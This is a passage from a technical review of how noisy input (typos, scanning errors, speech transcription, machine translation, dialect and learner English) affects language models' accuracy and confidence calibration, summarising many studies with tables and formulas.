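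The size of these losses also depends heavily on the experimental set-up. In the main results, swapping letters at a 10% rate lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on school mathematics by 28 points. In another experiment in the same paper, with the same model, benchmark and rate, the loss was about 1 point. Comparisons between models given the same corrupted questions are more trustworthy than the absolute losses, which are several times those in MulTypo at the same nominal rate.

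Scale didn't remove the problem in other tests of recent models either. Lee and Lee found that errors inside Korean syllables lowered accuracy more than missing spaces did, both in smaller models and in Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. In *Brittlebench*, word-level changes such as typos lowered even the largest models' scores by several points, and Claude Opus 4.5 lost about as much as open models.

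All of this evidence concerns accuracy. On text with neighbouring-key errors, GPT-5.4 would have to lower its average confidence by about 9 points without reasoning, and by about 15 with reasoning, to stay as well calibrated as before. It is unknown whether it does. Reasoning could also make any miscalibration harder to detect, because the model's confidence in its answer tokens doesn't reflect uncertainty about the reasoning itself.

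### Claude models on a coding benchmark

*Adding Typos Made Haiku's Accuracy Go Up*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an apparent exception to the usual harm from typos. The experiment added typos to BigCodeBench programming tasks at rates of up to 16% and tested several of Anthropic's Claude models with extended thinking switched off. At the highest rate, accuracy fell by 9% for Opus, the larger model, and rose by 22% for the smaller Haiku.

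Haiku's answers got shorter as the typos increased, which is evidence against the initial suspicion that harder text made it put in more effort. The effect appeared in both Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5, but not in small models from four other families, or when Haiku answered two sets of general reasoning and science questions.

Haiku's improvement with more typos came from the grading program, which checked only the last block of code in each answer. Haiku often wrote several blocks. With more typos, about 20% of its answers changed from several blocks to one, so the program checked the right code more often. When every block was graded, the improvement disappeared.

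One reader asked whether typos might help by splitting the question into more tokens, giving the model more processing before it answers, much as repeating a question can. If so, the improvement should have persisted under better grading, but it disappeared.

The experiment did not measure confidence, but the same grading fault would distort measured calibration. Changes to the grading program alone moved Haiku's score from 31% to 53%. If its average confidence had been 0.60, it would have looked overconfident by 29 points under the first program and by 7 under the second. If typos also change the format of the answers, the grading error differs between clean and corrupted text, so subtracting the clean result doesn't remove it. Researchers should therefore grade a sample of answers from each corruption rate by hand, especially when a model seems to improve.

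The post puts the human typo rate at about 3% and reports that the models were mostly robust up to that level. Many of the larger losses in this literature were measured at rates of 10% or more, so they are a poor estimate of the loss from typing errors alone in a typical message.

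## Scanned, transcribed and machine-translated text

Unlike a typo such as "diided", errors from scanning, speech recognition and machine translation often don't show in the text, because the software usually outputs real words even when it is wrong. The software may have given two readings almost the same probability, but the language model normally receives only the chosen one, without its probability.

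The table shows one error of each kind. The speech example comes from *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades* (Jung and Choi, 2026), which translates it from Korean. The other two examples are invented.

| Source | Original | Text the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned invoice | Total due: €3,180 | Total due: €8,180 |
| Spoken question | What was the calendar of the Qing dynasty? | What was the calendar of the first dynasty? |
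| Translated German leaflet | Nicht mit Milch einnehmen (do not take with milk) | Take with milk |

In each case, the model can give a confident answer that fits the text it received but is wrong for the original.

### Uncertainty lost between two programs

Suppose the program that reads the invoice gives the first digit a probability of 0.55 of being an 8 and 0.40 of being a 3. It writes "8". A language model asked for the total then copies €8,180 with a confidence of 0.99. If *x* is the scan, *t* a possible text and *a* an answer, the probability of the answer should take every possible text into account:

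$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_t P(t\mid x)\,P(a\mid t)$$

The language model supplies only the last factor, for the one text it received. The right confidence in €8,180 is about 0.55 × 0.99 = 0.54.

Agreement among samples doesn't reveal the wrong digit, although it was better calibrated than answer-token confidence on misspelled mathematics questions. Every sample starts from the same wrong digit, so all of them can agree on €8,180.

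The language model could still be calibrated on average. If the scanning program misreads 4% of totals, a confidence of 0.96 in every total would be about right. But a clear total and a smudged one would get the same confidence, so it wouldn't help anyone decide which invoices to check. To distinguish them, the model needs information from the scanning program or a clue in the rest of the text.

### Character errors and question answering

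Optical character recognition (OCR) converts page images into text. The usual measure of its mistakes is the character error rate, which compares the result with a correct text of *N* characters:

$$\text{CER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

Here *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of replaced, missing and added characters, and their sum is the Levenshtein distance between the two texts. The word error rate applies the same calculation to words. Both rates can exceed 100% if the program adds a lot of text.

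*MultiOCR-QA* (Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a historical German document: "Der Bericht der Lagsatzungsgesandtschaft wird verlesen undvon Hrn. Bürgermeistet Mousson". "Lagsatzungsgesandtschaft" should start with a T, "undvon" needs a space, and "Bürgermeistet" should end in an r. Those three edits in 89 characters make a character error rate of 3.4%. The word error rate is 36%, or four edits in 11 words, because the lost space counts as one wrong word and one missing word.

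The study by Piryani and colleagues has about 60,000 questions on historical texts in English, French and German. They gave six open models each passage as raw OCR text and as corrected text, and measured accuracy but not confidence. The table shows how often responses contained the reference answer.

| Model | English, corrected → raw | French, corrected → raw |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 57.4 → 48.7 | 54.8 → 43.0 |
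| Llama-3.1 8B | 59.3 → 52.0 | 51.4 → 41.3 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 53.2 → 49.2 | 52.6 → 42.1 |
| Mixtral | 57.9 → 51.4 | 48.3 → 39.0 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 53.4 → 48.8 | 54.0 → 43.2 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 60.0 → 54.3 | 57.6 → 46.1 |

The French passages had about half the character error rate of the English ones (5.2% compared with 9.9%), but every model lost more points on them. This may be because most of the English reference text comes from a newspaper collection that GPT-3.5 had corrected, and errors may remain in it. On 513 English questions with manually corrected text, Gemma's score fell from 58.1 to 46.2, about three times its loss on the full English set. Its average confidence on those questions would have to fall by about 12 points to match that drop.

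The German results are hard to interpret. Raw OCR text lowered the scores by about 60 to 66%, but no model scored above 18 even with corrected text. Native speakers rated a sample of the German reference answers 1.6 out of 5 for correctness, and Piryani and colleagues attribute the low rating to errors in the corrected text.

Replaced characters did the most harm in English and French. In English they were also the most common error, with about 75 per paragraph compared with 39 insertions and 12 deletions, so paragraphs with many replacements were probably more damaged overall. The French evidence is stronger because deletions outnumbered replacements there. The paper is inconsistent about insertions and deletions. It counts the edits needed to repair the text, so an "insertion" is a missing character, but in its discussion the word means an extra character.

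The researchers also had Gemma correct the OCR text before answering the 513 questions. Exact matches rose from 9.4% to 12.3%, but the score for responses that contained the answer fell from 46.2 to 43.1. Automatic correction could also harm calibration if it replaces a garbled word with a plausible wrong one, because this removes a sign that the answer is doubtful.

In *An Assessment of the Impact of OCR Noise on Language Models*, Todorov and Colavizza (2022) studied damage to the training text. They trained pairs of small models from scratch, one on OCR text and one on the correct version, and compared each word's closest neighbours in the two models. The neighbours matched less as OCR quality fell, and BERT diverged more than simpler models on these small collections. They did not measure confidence, and newer models train on far more text, so the result is weak evidence of how a current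 model handles a badly scanned page.

### Searching scanned documents

Many organisations use retrieval-augmented generation to answer questions from scanned documents. A search program finds relevant passages, and a language model answers from them. OCR errors can make the search miss the right passage or corrupt the content of the passage it finds. If the passage is missing, the model may detect that it has no evidence, but a misread passage appears to be good evidence for a wrong answer.

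Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested OCR programs in *OCR Hinders RAG*, using 8,498 questions about 8,561 pages. Answers based on the best program's text scored 31.1, 14% lower than the 36.1 for correct text. Severe recognition errors nearly halved the performance of most of the search programs and language models. The number of character errors did not reliably predict the harm. The OCR program Marker made more character errors than MinerU, but searches of Marker's text scored 56.6, compared with 50.1 for MinerU's.

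Layout and formatting explain part of this mismatch. Sun, wangdexian and colleagues (2026), in *When Good OCR Is Not Enough*, describe a contract whose ninety-day deadline had been crossed out and replaced with sixty. The OCR program read every character correctly but dropped the crossing-out, which left "ninety (90) sixty (60) days". The language model flagged the contradiction and attributed it to drafting errors. Low confidence in either deadline would be appropriate, because the text alone doesn't show which one applies.

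On documents where formatting carries meaning, OCR accuracy was 82.9% but answer accuracy was only 52.8%. On watermarked pages, answer accuracy was higher than OCR accuracy (90.2% against 80.5%) because the model could fill in damaged characters from context. With one OCR program, the share of evidence found and the accuracy of the answers both fell by 20 to 22 points on very wide and very long pages, while on documents with meaningful formatting the share of evidence found fell by only 11 points and accuracy by 41. Most of the wrong answers on these documents therefore came from passages that the search had found, which is the more dangerous case for calibration. Neither retrieval study recorded confidence.

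### Confidence on scanned documents

*LLM-supported document separation for printed reviews from zbMATH Open* (2026) is a small study that used a language model to split OCR text from scanned pages of mathematical reviews into separate documents, and saved the model's token probabilities. It reports 18 documents with errors, and almost all the token probabilities in them were 1.0. Of the ten documents with the lowest probabilities, fewer than five contained errors. The OCR program's own confidence was not a reliable warning by itself either. The high token probabilities are unsurprising if most of the output was copied text, because only a few tokens would mark where the model chose to split. The study has no comparison with clean text, so it is unclear how much the scanning errors contributed.

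In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two models extract fields such as dates and totals directly from page images of invoices and order forms. They asked each model to state its confidence and also measured agreement among five samples. The table gives selective AUROC, with Qwen3.6-27B first and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite second.

| Documents | Agreement among samples | Stated confidence | Combined score |
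|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | 0.73 / 0.66 | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.91 / 0.91 |
| Synthetic invoices | 0.61 / 0.54 | 0.61 / 0.60 | 0.99 / 1.00 |
| Advertising orders | 0.63 / 0.56 | 0.60 / 0.55 | 0.92 / 0.93 |

Measuring agreement between repeated answers took five times as many calls as using the model's stated confidence and was mostly no better. Jin and colleagues explain that many errors were systematic, so the model returned the same wrong value every time. In one case, it gave the date the page was printed instead of the date of issue, with a stated confidence of 0.94.

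The combined score adds outside evidence, such as the sharpness of the image, whether a separate OCR program read the same value, and whether the value is where that field normally appears. A small model trained on labelled fields converts this evidence into a probability. Part of the combined score's advantage may come from those labels, which the other two methods didn't have. In the print date example, the combined score was 0.08. The position information contributed most, so OCR uncertainty alone would probably work less well.

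### Speech recognition in noise

Speech researchers usually report the word error rate, which gives every word the same weight. In an example from *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), a recogniser transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", a word error rate of 50%, and the language model that received the transcript selected the wrong action. Transcribing "Please heat down" as "Heat down" would give a rate of 33% but do no harm.

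Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, compared a speech recogniser's confidence with the accuracy of its transcripts. They tested a medium-sized English version of OpenAI's Whisper on 400 sentences mixed with speech-like noise at 29 levels. At 0 decibels (dB), speech and noise are equally strong, and at −10 dB the noise has ten times the power of the speech. They measured confidence as the probability that Whisper gave to each token it wrote.

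| Speech relative to noise | ECE | Tokens that were wrong with confidence above 0.7 | ECE after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 dB | 0.041 | 5.0% | 0.034 |
| 0 to 5 dB | 0.036 | 5.0% | 0.046 |
| −5 to 0 dB | 0.038 | 5.1% | 0.076 |
| −10 to −5 dB | 0.057 | 8.1% | 0.052 |
| −15 to −10 dB | 0.112 | 12.7% | 0.061 |
| −18 to −15 dB | 0.240 | 22.4% | 0.135 |

Whisper's word error rate began to rise quickly below 0 dB, but its ECE stayed near 0.04 until about −5 dB, so its confidence must have fallen roughly in step with its accuracy over that range. In heavier noise, confidence no longer fell in step with accuracy, and between about 8 and 22% of all tokens were both wrong and confident.

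The last column shows a correction that Huo and colleagues trained on very noisy speech. It lowers the confidence of tokens that are likely to be overconfident. This helps in heavy noise, but it doubled the ECE between −5 and 0 dB because confidence in that range was already about right.

These figures leave out transcripts that looked like obvious hallucinations, meaning text that the recogniser invented. Such text is hard to detect, and a language model that receives it has no way to distinguish it from words that someone spoke. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) tried to detect Whisper's hallucinations from the three signals that Whisper uses to check its own output: the average token probability, how repetitive the text is, and the probability that nobody is speaking. The F1 score, which balances missed hallucinations against false alarms, was only 23.6%. In *Whisper-Aware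 LLM* (2026), several strong recognisers wrote text for more than a quarter of recordings that contained only noise, while a recogniser trained to respond to uncertainty in the signal wrote text for 4.5% of them.

### The model that reads the transcript

A recogniser can be well calibrated even when the language model that reads its output is not. In the question about the Qing dynasty, Whisper could give "first" a well-calibrated probability of 0.6, and the language model could still answer with a confidence of 0.99 because it was not given that probability. No published study appears to have measured how well a language model's confidence matches its accuracy on speech transcripts.

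Jung and Choi's experiment shows how much that confidence would have to drop. They had a synthetic voice read 1,500 Korean questions, added noise, and transcribed the result with a large version of Whisper. Four language models then answered each question from a clean written passage. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers for three of the models.

| Question the model received | Character error rate | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | EXAONE-32B |
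|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0% | 72.9% | 75.4% | 78.2% |
| Speech without noise | 3.2% | 72.3% | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| 5 dB | 6.9% | 70.5% | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| 0 dB | 11.4% | 67.8% | 70.5% | 72.3% |
| −5 dB | 25.8% | 59.0% | 62.3% | 63.8% |
| −10 dB | 49.8% | 45.6% | 50.5% | 51.5% |

The models lost only two or three points in moderate noise, so their confidence could stay almost unchanged without much harm to calibration. At −10 dB they lost 25 to 27 points. The larger models lost nearly as much as the smaller one, which fits the idea that the transcript no longer contained the information. Models that also had to find the passage would probably lose more.

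An average error rate also doesn't show which character was wrong. In 1,206 cases the transcript differed from the question by a single character, and Qwen2.5-7B answered 53% of these correctly. It scored 73% on the original text, but that figure covers all the questions. Jung and Choi don't give the original score for the affected ones, so the loss from one wrong character could be smaller or larger than 20 points.

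In another condition, the researchers told the models that the question came from speech recognition and might contain errors. Accuracy changed by less than one point for three models and fell by 3.5 points for the fourth. A general warning like this might still improve calibration by lowering a model's stated confidence, but the model couldn't tell from it which questions to doubt.

Qwen2.5-Omni-7B processes the recording directly, without a transcript. It is built on the same 7-billion-parameter language model as the version with a transcript, and beat it by 3.8 points on speech without noise and by 9.9 points at −10 dB. It also scored 76.1% on speech without noise, more than the text model scored on the original written questions, so some of its advantage must come from something other than avoiding transcription errors. The increase in the gap, about 6 points, is therefore a better estimate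 of the benefit of processing audio directly in heavy noise.

Models that take audio directly may keep some of the uncertainty that a transcript loses. *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs* (Grace and Wang, 2026) tested four open models of this kind. Removing the audio lowered the AUROC for detecting wrong answers by 0.10 on average, while removing the question lowered it by only 0.01. The models' confidence therefore depends on the audio. The experiment removed the audio completely, so it doesn't show whether confidence falls by the right amount when the audio is noisy.

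### Translation errors

A bad translation may contain untranslated words, repeated phrases or broken grammar, which a model or a reader could treat as a warning. A fluent mistranslation such as "Take with milk" has no such signs. As translation programs become more fluent, a larger share of their remaining errors is likely to be of this kind. Detecting them requires the original text or knowledge of the subject.

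Translation often follows speech recognition, and the errors can add up. *VākQA* (2026) tested spoken questions in Telugu. In one question, the recogniser replaced the word for ringworm with a similar-sounding one, and the answer changed from "fungus" to "heat". Transcripts from this recogniser made the answers worse for 11.9% of the questions and better for 4.8%.

Translating correct transcripts lowered the average answer score from 3.63 to 2.74. Systems that used both speech recognition and translation scored between 2.44 and 2.80, so translation seems to cause most of the loss. The reported results cover answer quality but not confidence.

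*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) compared calibration across languages using parallel versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam originally written in English. Among the answers that GPT-4o worded confidently, 11% were wrong in English and 18% were wrong in Mandarin. The difference could come from GPT-4o's weaker command of Mandarin, from faults in the translated questions, or from differences in how the two languages express certainty.

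*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) tested a Qwen model on unrelated sets of medical questions in English and Arabic. When the model answered only the 20% of questions on which it was most confident, 10% of its English answers and 35% of its Arabic answers were wrong. Using unrelated sets avoids errors from translating one into the other, but the gap may arise because the Arabic questions are harder.

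*Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025) is the closest test of translation itself. It asked models for their stated confidence on questions in the original language and after translation into English. Surprisingly, translation lowered the ECE both for general questions and for questions about one language's culture, but it improved the answers only for the general ones. If the models were overconfident, as is usual for stated confidence, their confidence on the culture-specific questions must have fallen after translation.

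Translation errors might therefore matter less for calibration than the language of the question. But the average mixes good translations with bad ones. A direct test would be to give a model human and machine translations of the same questions and compare its calibration where the two differ in meaning.

### When the answer cannot be recovered

A model can sometimes use the rest of the text to correct an error. If the invoice also lists a net amount of €3,000 and tax of €180, the total of €8,180 must be wrong, and a model that checks the sum could restore €3,180 with high confidence. It could not detect the mistake if the invoice showed only the total.

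The scan itself can also lack the information. If the first digit of a total is a blot and all nine possible digits are equally likely, no answer should have a confidence above 0.11. A model that gives a total anyway should report that low confidence, but it would be better to say that the amount is unreadable. A test on real documents should keep such cases and report them separately, since removing them would hide a model's tendency to invent amounts.

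Choi, Paul and Singh (2026), in *CARLAR Influence*, tested language models on images of cheques, which state the amount once in figures and once in words. On 124 of the cheques, the two amounts were known to differ. With the figures blacked out, GPT-4.1 returned the same amount for both fields on 71% of these cheques, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 52%. The models could not recover the hidden amount, so they had probably filled it in from the words.

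That guess is sensible on an ordinary cheque, where the two amounts match, but here it hid the discrepancy that a bank wants to find. In a separate run, GPT-4.1's average confidence in the amounts in figures was 94.9 out of 100 when its two answers matched but the recorded amounts differed, compared with 83.7 overall. Claude's confidence was lower in such cases, at 65.2 compared with 75.9 overall.

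The paper also reports an ECE of up to 0.93 for these cases. That figure overstates the problem on normal cheques because it covers only cases where at least one of the two amounts had to be wrong. Selecting such cases makes accuracy low regardless of how good the model's confidence estimates are.

Speech recognisers can rarely leave a gap in a transcript. *RAS* (2026) attributes many fluent but wrong transcripts to recognisers having to write something even when the sound is too weak to support it. It proposes letting the recogniser abstain on a single stretch of speech and keep the rest of the sentence. A marked gap would show the language model that part of the question is missing, which a confident guess hides.

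### Passing the uncertainty on

The most direct remedy is to give the language model several readings instead of one. *Device-Directed Speech Detection for Follow-up Conversations Using Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example prompt that lists "turn it up a bit", "turn it up a bet" and "term it up a pit", with costs of −81.4, −78.1 and −75.9. A lower cost means that the recogniser assigned the reading a higher probability. A language model that wasn't trained on such costs can use their order, but it can't work out from a difference of 3.3 how much more probable the first reading is than the second, so probabilities would be easier to use.

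A word confusion network lists the alternative words at each position, such as "turn/term it up a bit/bet/pit". It is more compact than a list of complete sentences, which repeats the words that all the possible transcriptions share. *Towards ASR Robust Spoken Language Understanding Through In-Context Learning* (2024) put such networks into the prompt and found that model size was critical, while instructions and worked examples each improved performance. Small models may therefore gain little from the extra information.

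The language model can also answer each reading separately. The system then weights the answers by the recogniser's probabilities, as in the formula for the invoice. With the probabilities given there, €8,180 would get a confidence of 0.54 and €3,180 would get 0.40, which is a clear reason to check the scan. This method needs one model call per reading, and the resulting confidences are only as reliable as the recogniser's probabilities. In the heaviest noise tested by Huo and colleagues, Whisper's probabilities were off by 0.24 on average.

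Other methods use only the recogniser's confidence. In *Towards interfacing large language models with ASR systems using confidence measures*, Naderi, Hermann and colleagues (2024) sent a transcript to a language model for correction only when the recogniser's confidence was low. This left transcripts that were probably already right unchanged and improved results for the weaker recognisers.

*Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (2025) gave the confidence scores to the correcting model. In one example, the model changed a correct "teased" to the more common word "asked" without the scores, but left it alone when given them. On one dataset, the model with the scores tried to correct 75% of the low-confidence sentences and 20% of the others. Low-confidence sentences contain more errors, so any good corrector should show some of this difference.

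OCR confidence can serve the same purpose. *Confidence-Aware Document OCR Error Detection* (2024) combined it with BERT's token embeddings to detect OCR errors. Because OCR programs differ in calibration, the method has a setting for how heavily to rely on their confidence. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) matched each value that a language model extracted to the corresponding words on the page and included the OCR confidence of those words in a combined score. The results of Jin and colleagues suggest that such combinations can rank answers far better than the model's own confidence does. For speech, no one seems to have tested whether alternative readings improve the calibration of the final answer.

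When a speaker is present, the system can ask for the missing information. In *Ask, Don't Guess*, Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026) built a detector that marks stretches of a transcript while the person is still talking. They trained it by comparing transcripts of the same speech from a distant and a close microphone, so it learned to find errors that a clearer recording would fix. Repeating a word more clearly would not distinguish it from another that sounds exactly the same, so the detector learns not to mark such words.

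The system then quotes two words and asks the speaker what they said between them, and a language model inserts the repeated words without changing the rest. This lowered the word error rate by up to 24%. With the threshold set so that 70% of the marked tokens were real errors, the detector found 39% of the errors in one set of meeting recordings, compared with 26% for the best earlier method. Most errors therefore still reached the transcript without the system asking the speaker about them.

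## Spelling by dialect speakers, language learners and social media users

A person who writes "Imma stay in my room" instead of "I'm going to stay in my room" has usually made no mistake, unlike a scanner that turns €3,180 into €8,180. "Imma" is an ordinary form in African American English, a variety with its own consistent grammar and over 30 million speakers. One useful test is to treat a word as an error if the writer would change it on rereading the message, and as a valid variant otherwise.

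| Kind of text | Example | Standard form | Usually an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect | Imma stay in my room | I'm going to | No |
| Learner's misspelling | I have an apointment | appointment | Yes |
| Abbreviation | idk if ur coming | I don't know, you're | No |
| Lengthened word | the wait was soooo long | so | No |
| Romanized text | "nahi" or "nahin" (Hindi for "no" or "not") | None in Latin letters | No |

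One message can contain both kinds. In "Imma be thier at 6", only "thier" is an error.

### When correction changes the meaning

In African American English, "He be working" means that he works regularly. A program that corrects it to "He is working" changes the meaning to say that he is working now. "He don't take no breaks" means that he takes none, but a model that treats the two negatives as a positive could conclude that he takes some. Changing "soooo long" to "so long" removes emphasis that may matter when a model judges how angry a customer is. An English spelling corrector could change the romanized Hindi word "hai" ("is") to "hi".

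*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) measured how much a model's answers change when tweets in African American English are translated into Standard English. A Gemini model translated 17,479 tweets, and six open models then labelled both versions of each tweet as positive, negative or neutral. The two labels differed for 15% to 53% of the tweets, depending on the model.

Bad translations could cause some of these differences. To check, the researchers translated the standard version back into African American English and kept only tweets whose label stayed the same after back-translation and whose back-translation sounded natural to native speakers. Gemma 3 gave both versions the same label for 84.9% of all tweets and 86.6% of the selected ones, so translation errors seem to explain little of its disagreement. These figures don't show which label was right or how confident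 the model was. The dataset leaves out emojis and tweets of fewer than ten words, so it covers only part of what people write on social media.

Collections of real errors can also contain valid variants. In *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025) built the WikiTypos collection by comparing successive versions of Wikipedia articles and keeping pairs of words that differ by one character. An editor who changes "colour" to "color" produces such a pair, although both spellings are correct. *Robustification of Multilingual Language Models to Real-world Noise in Crosslingual Zero-shot Settings* (2022) also used corrections from existing texts, and acknowledges that some of them may reflect language variation instead of errors.

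### Calibration disparities

A calibration disparity is a difference in calibration between two groups of users. With *c* for average confidence and *a* for accuracy, the disparity in overconfidence between groups A and B is

$$D=(c_B-a_B)-(c_A-a_A)$$

In this invented example, a model gives 1,000 answers to each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 600 answers with confidence 0.9 | 540 right | 480 right |
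| 400 answers with confidence 0.6 | 240 right | 180 right |
| Average confidence | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Accuracy | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 0.12 |
| Wrong answers with confidence above 0.8 | 60 | 120 |

The disparity is 0.12. A system that accepts every answer with confidence above 0.8 accepts 600 answers for each group, but group B receives twice as many wrong ones.

A test on mixed traffic could easily miss this. If group B writes 10% of the messages, the ECE across all answers is only 0.012. *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (Chen, Perez-Lebel et al., 2024) makes the same criticism of existing calibration methods, which typically aim at average performance. Its groups are nationalities and similar categories, not groups of writers.

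Researchers can also define the disparity as the difference in ECE between groups, but this can hide errors in opposite directions. If a model is overconfident by 8 points in every bin for one group and underconfident by 8 points in every bin for the other, both groups have an ECE of 0.08, even though their overconfidence differs by 16 points. ECE also tends to be too high in small samples, so the smaller group can appear to have worse calibration even when the model is equally well calibrated for both.

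### Confidence across languages

Few studies seem to compare a model's confidence between groups of writers of the same language. The closest measurements compare confidence on the same questions in different languages. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) did this with decision models. In English, average confidence was 0.4 points above accuracy. In other languages, confidence fell about half as much as accuracy.

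The result resembles the invented example but is smaller. For each model, the researchers chose the lowest confidence threshold that gave 95% accuracy in English. On new questions, the accepted answers were 94.9% accurate in English and 92.5% accurate in the other languages, so the share of wrong answers rose from 5.1% to 7.5%. Confidence also ranked the answers less well, and selective AUROC fell from 0.889 to 0.867. The disparity depended on the task. On reasoning questions, confidence and accuracy both fell by 1.4 points, but on knowledge questions confidence fell only about half as much as accuracy.

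Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues (2026), in *Does System One Transfer?*, expected a similar disparity for regional languages of Indonesia but mostly didn't find one. They had Jev, a commercial decision model, judge the sentiment or emotion of sentences that native speakers had translated from Indonesian into languages such as Javanese and Buginese. The table shows how its results on regional languages differed from those on Indonesian.

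| Dataset | Difference in ECE | Difference in overconfidence | Difference in AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| NusaX, sentiment | −0.036 | −0.040 | +0.058 |
| NusaTranslation, sentiment | −0.020 | −0.023 | +0.039 |
| NusaTranslation, emotion | +0.010 | +0.017 | +0.090 |

On the two sentiment datasets, Jev's confidence fell by 2 to 4 points more than its accuracy. On the emotion dataset, its confidence fell slightly less than its accuracy, but the interval for that difference includes zero. Part of the improvement in ECE on NusaX may be due to sample size, because there were only 400 Indonesian sentences, compared with 4,000 regional ones. Overconfidence, which doesn't have this sample-size bias, also improved.

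These averages could hide a problem in a single language. Jev's accuracy on the Buginese sentences was 37 points lower than on their Indonesian originals, the largest gap of any language. If its confidence fell too little in Buginese and too much elsewhere, the two errors would partly cancel in the average.

Fadli and colleagues conclude that Jev's confidence is worse at ranking answers in regional languages. Their measure, AURC, sorts the *N* answers from most to least confident and averages the error rate among the top *k*:

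$$\text{AURC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\text{risk}(k)$$

Lower AURC is better, but AURC also rises when a model makes more errors. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, AURC is about equal to the overall error rate, so a fall in accuracy from 85% to 75% raises it from about 0.15 to 0.25 with no change in how well confidence ranks the answers. Jev was less accurate in the regional languages, which probably explains some of the increase in AURC. Selective AUROC would have separated the effect of lower accuracy from that of worse ranking.

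The study is also only an indirect guide to dialect spelling. Translators may stay closer to the Indonesian original than people do when they write spontaneously. Its most relevant result is that, within a language, Jev was more likely to be right when a regional sentence shared more characters with its Indonesian version. On NusaX, one standard deviation less overlap would lower an accuracy of 80% to about 74%.

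### Confidence and dialect

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, also predicted that Jev would be poorly calibrated on dialect, but its ECE on an Indian English task was 0.063, compared with a median of 0.157 on seven other short-text tasks. The next best of the 22 models compared had an ECE of 0.181. With 266 answers and 15 bins, even a perfectly calibrated model could have an expected ECE of about 0.07, so Jev may have had no calibration problem on this task.

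However, the task was to name the dialect features in a sentence, not to answer a question written in dialect, and there was no Standard English version for comparison. The result shows that dialect text doesn't always lead to poor calibration, but it doesn't measure how calibration differs between groups of writers.

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, had a language model rewrite multiple-choice questions in African American English and gave both versions to seven models. For 100 questions, they collected ten answers to each version and calculated the entropy of the answers, which is higher when the answers disagree more. The table shows results for four of the models.

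| Model | Accuracy, standard → dialect | Entropy, standard → dialect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 → 0.76 | 0.54 → 0.90 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.79 → 0.66 | 0.41 → 0.84 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.78 → 0.66 | 0.48 → 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.72 → 0.58 | 0.70 → 1.10 |

All seven models became less accurate and less consistent. If the paper uses natural logarithms, GPT-4's rise in entropy is comparable to a drop from eight matching answers out of ten to six. Agreement among samples therefore probably fell noticeably, as it should when accuracy falls. Zhou and colleagues don't report average agreement or ECE, so it's unclear whether agreement fell by the right amount.

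Qwen's answers were more consistent than GPT-4's on both versions, but fewer of them were right. If agreement between answers were used as the measure of confidence, Qwen would probably be the more overconfident of the two in either dialect.

The models' explanations also contained more tentative words when the question was in African American English, and more words expressing certainty when it was in Standard English. This fits the difference in accuracy, but counting such words doesn't measure confidence in an answer.

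### Dialect compared with typos

Random typos are a poor way to simulate dialect. For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2024), speakers of African American English rewrote 1,216 questions on programming, mathematics, logic and planning. With direct prompts, language models averaged 59.7% accuracy on the standard versions and 52.9% on the rewritten ones. The study didn't measure confidence.

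To test whether the models did worse on dialect only because the text was unfamiliar, the researchers added errors to the standard questions until they were as hard for the models to predict as the dialect versions. The two larger models in this test still did worse on dialect. A model that lowered its confidence based only on how unusual the text was could be well calibrated on typos and still overconfident on dialect.

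Some of the losses came from particular phrases. GPT-4o read "you gon' write a python function, python_function" as a general statement and missed that the last word was the required name. Tests that call the function by that name would then fail, even if the code was otherwise correct.

The drop in accuracy also varied greatly between tasks. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 83.2% to 71.6% overall, but about four fifths of that drop came from one set of 240 planning questions. Prompting the model to reason step by step reduced its loss on those questions from 47 points to 10. A single figure for the dialect gap can therefore depend heavily on one task and one prompt.

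### Learner English

Grammar and word choice may matter more than spelling in text by language learners. In *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions to imitate beginning learners of English from eight first-language backgrounds, then added typos with MulTypo. The table gives accuracy on the MMLU exam for two of their four models and two of the eight first languages.

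| Question text | ChatGPT-5.2: no typos | 10% typos | 70% typos | Qwen2.5-7B: no typos | 10% typos | 70% typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | 85.7% | 84.9% | 80.8% | 69.2% | 68.6% | 62.6% |
| Learner, French | 73.7% | 73.1% | 68.3% | 58.8% | 57.9% | 52.7% |
| Learner, Arabic | 68.8% | 68.4% | 64.1% | 55.3% | 54.2% | 49.5% |

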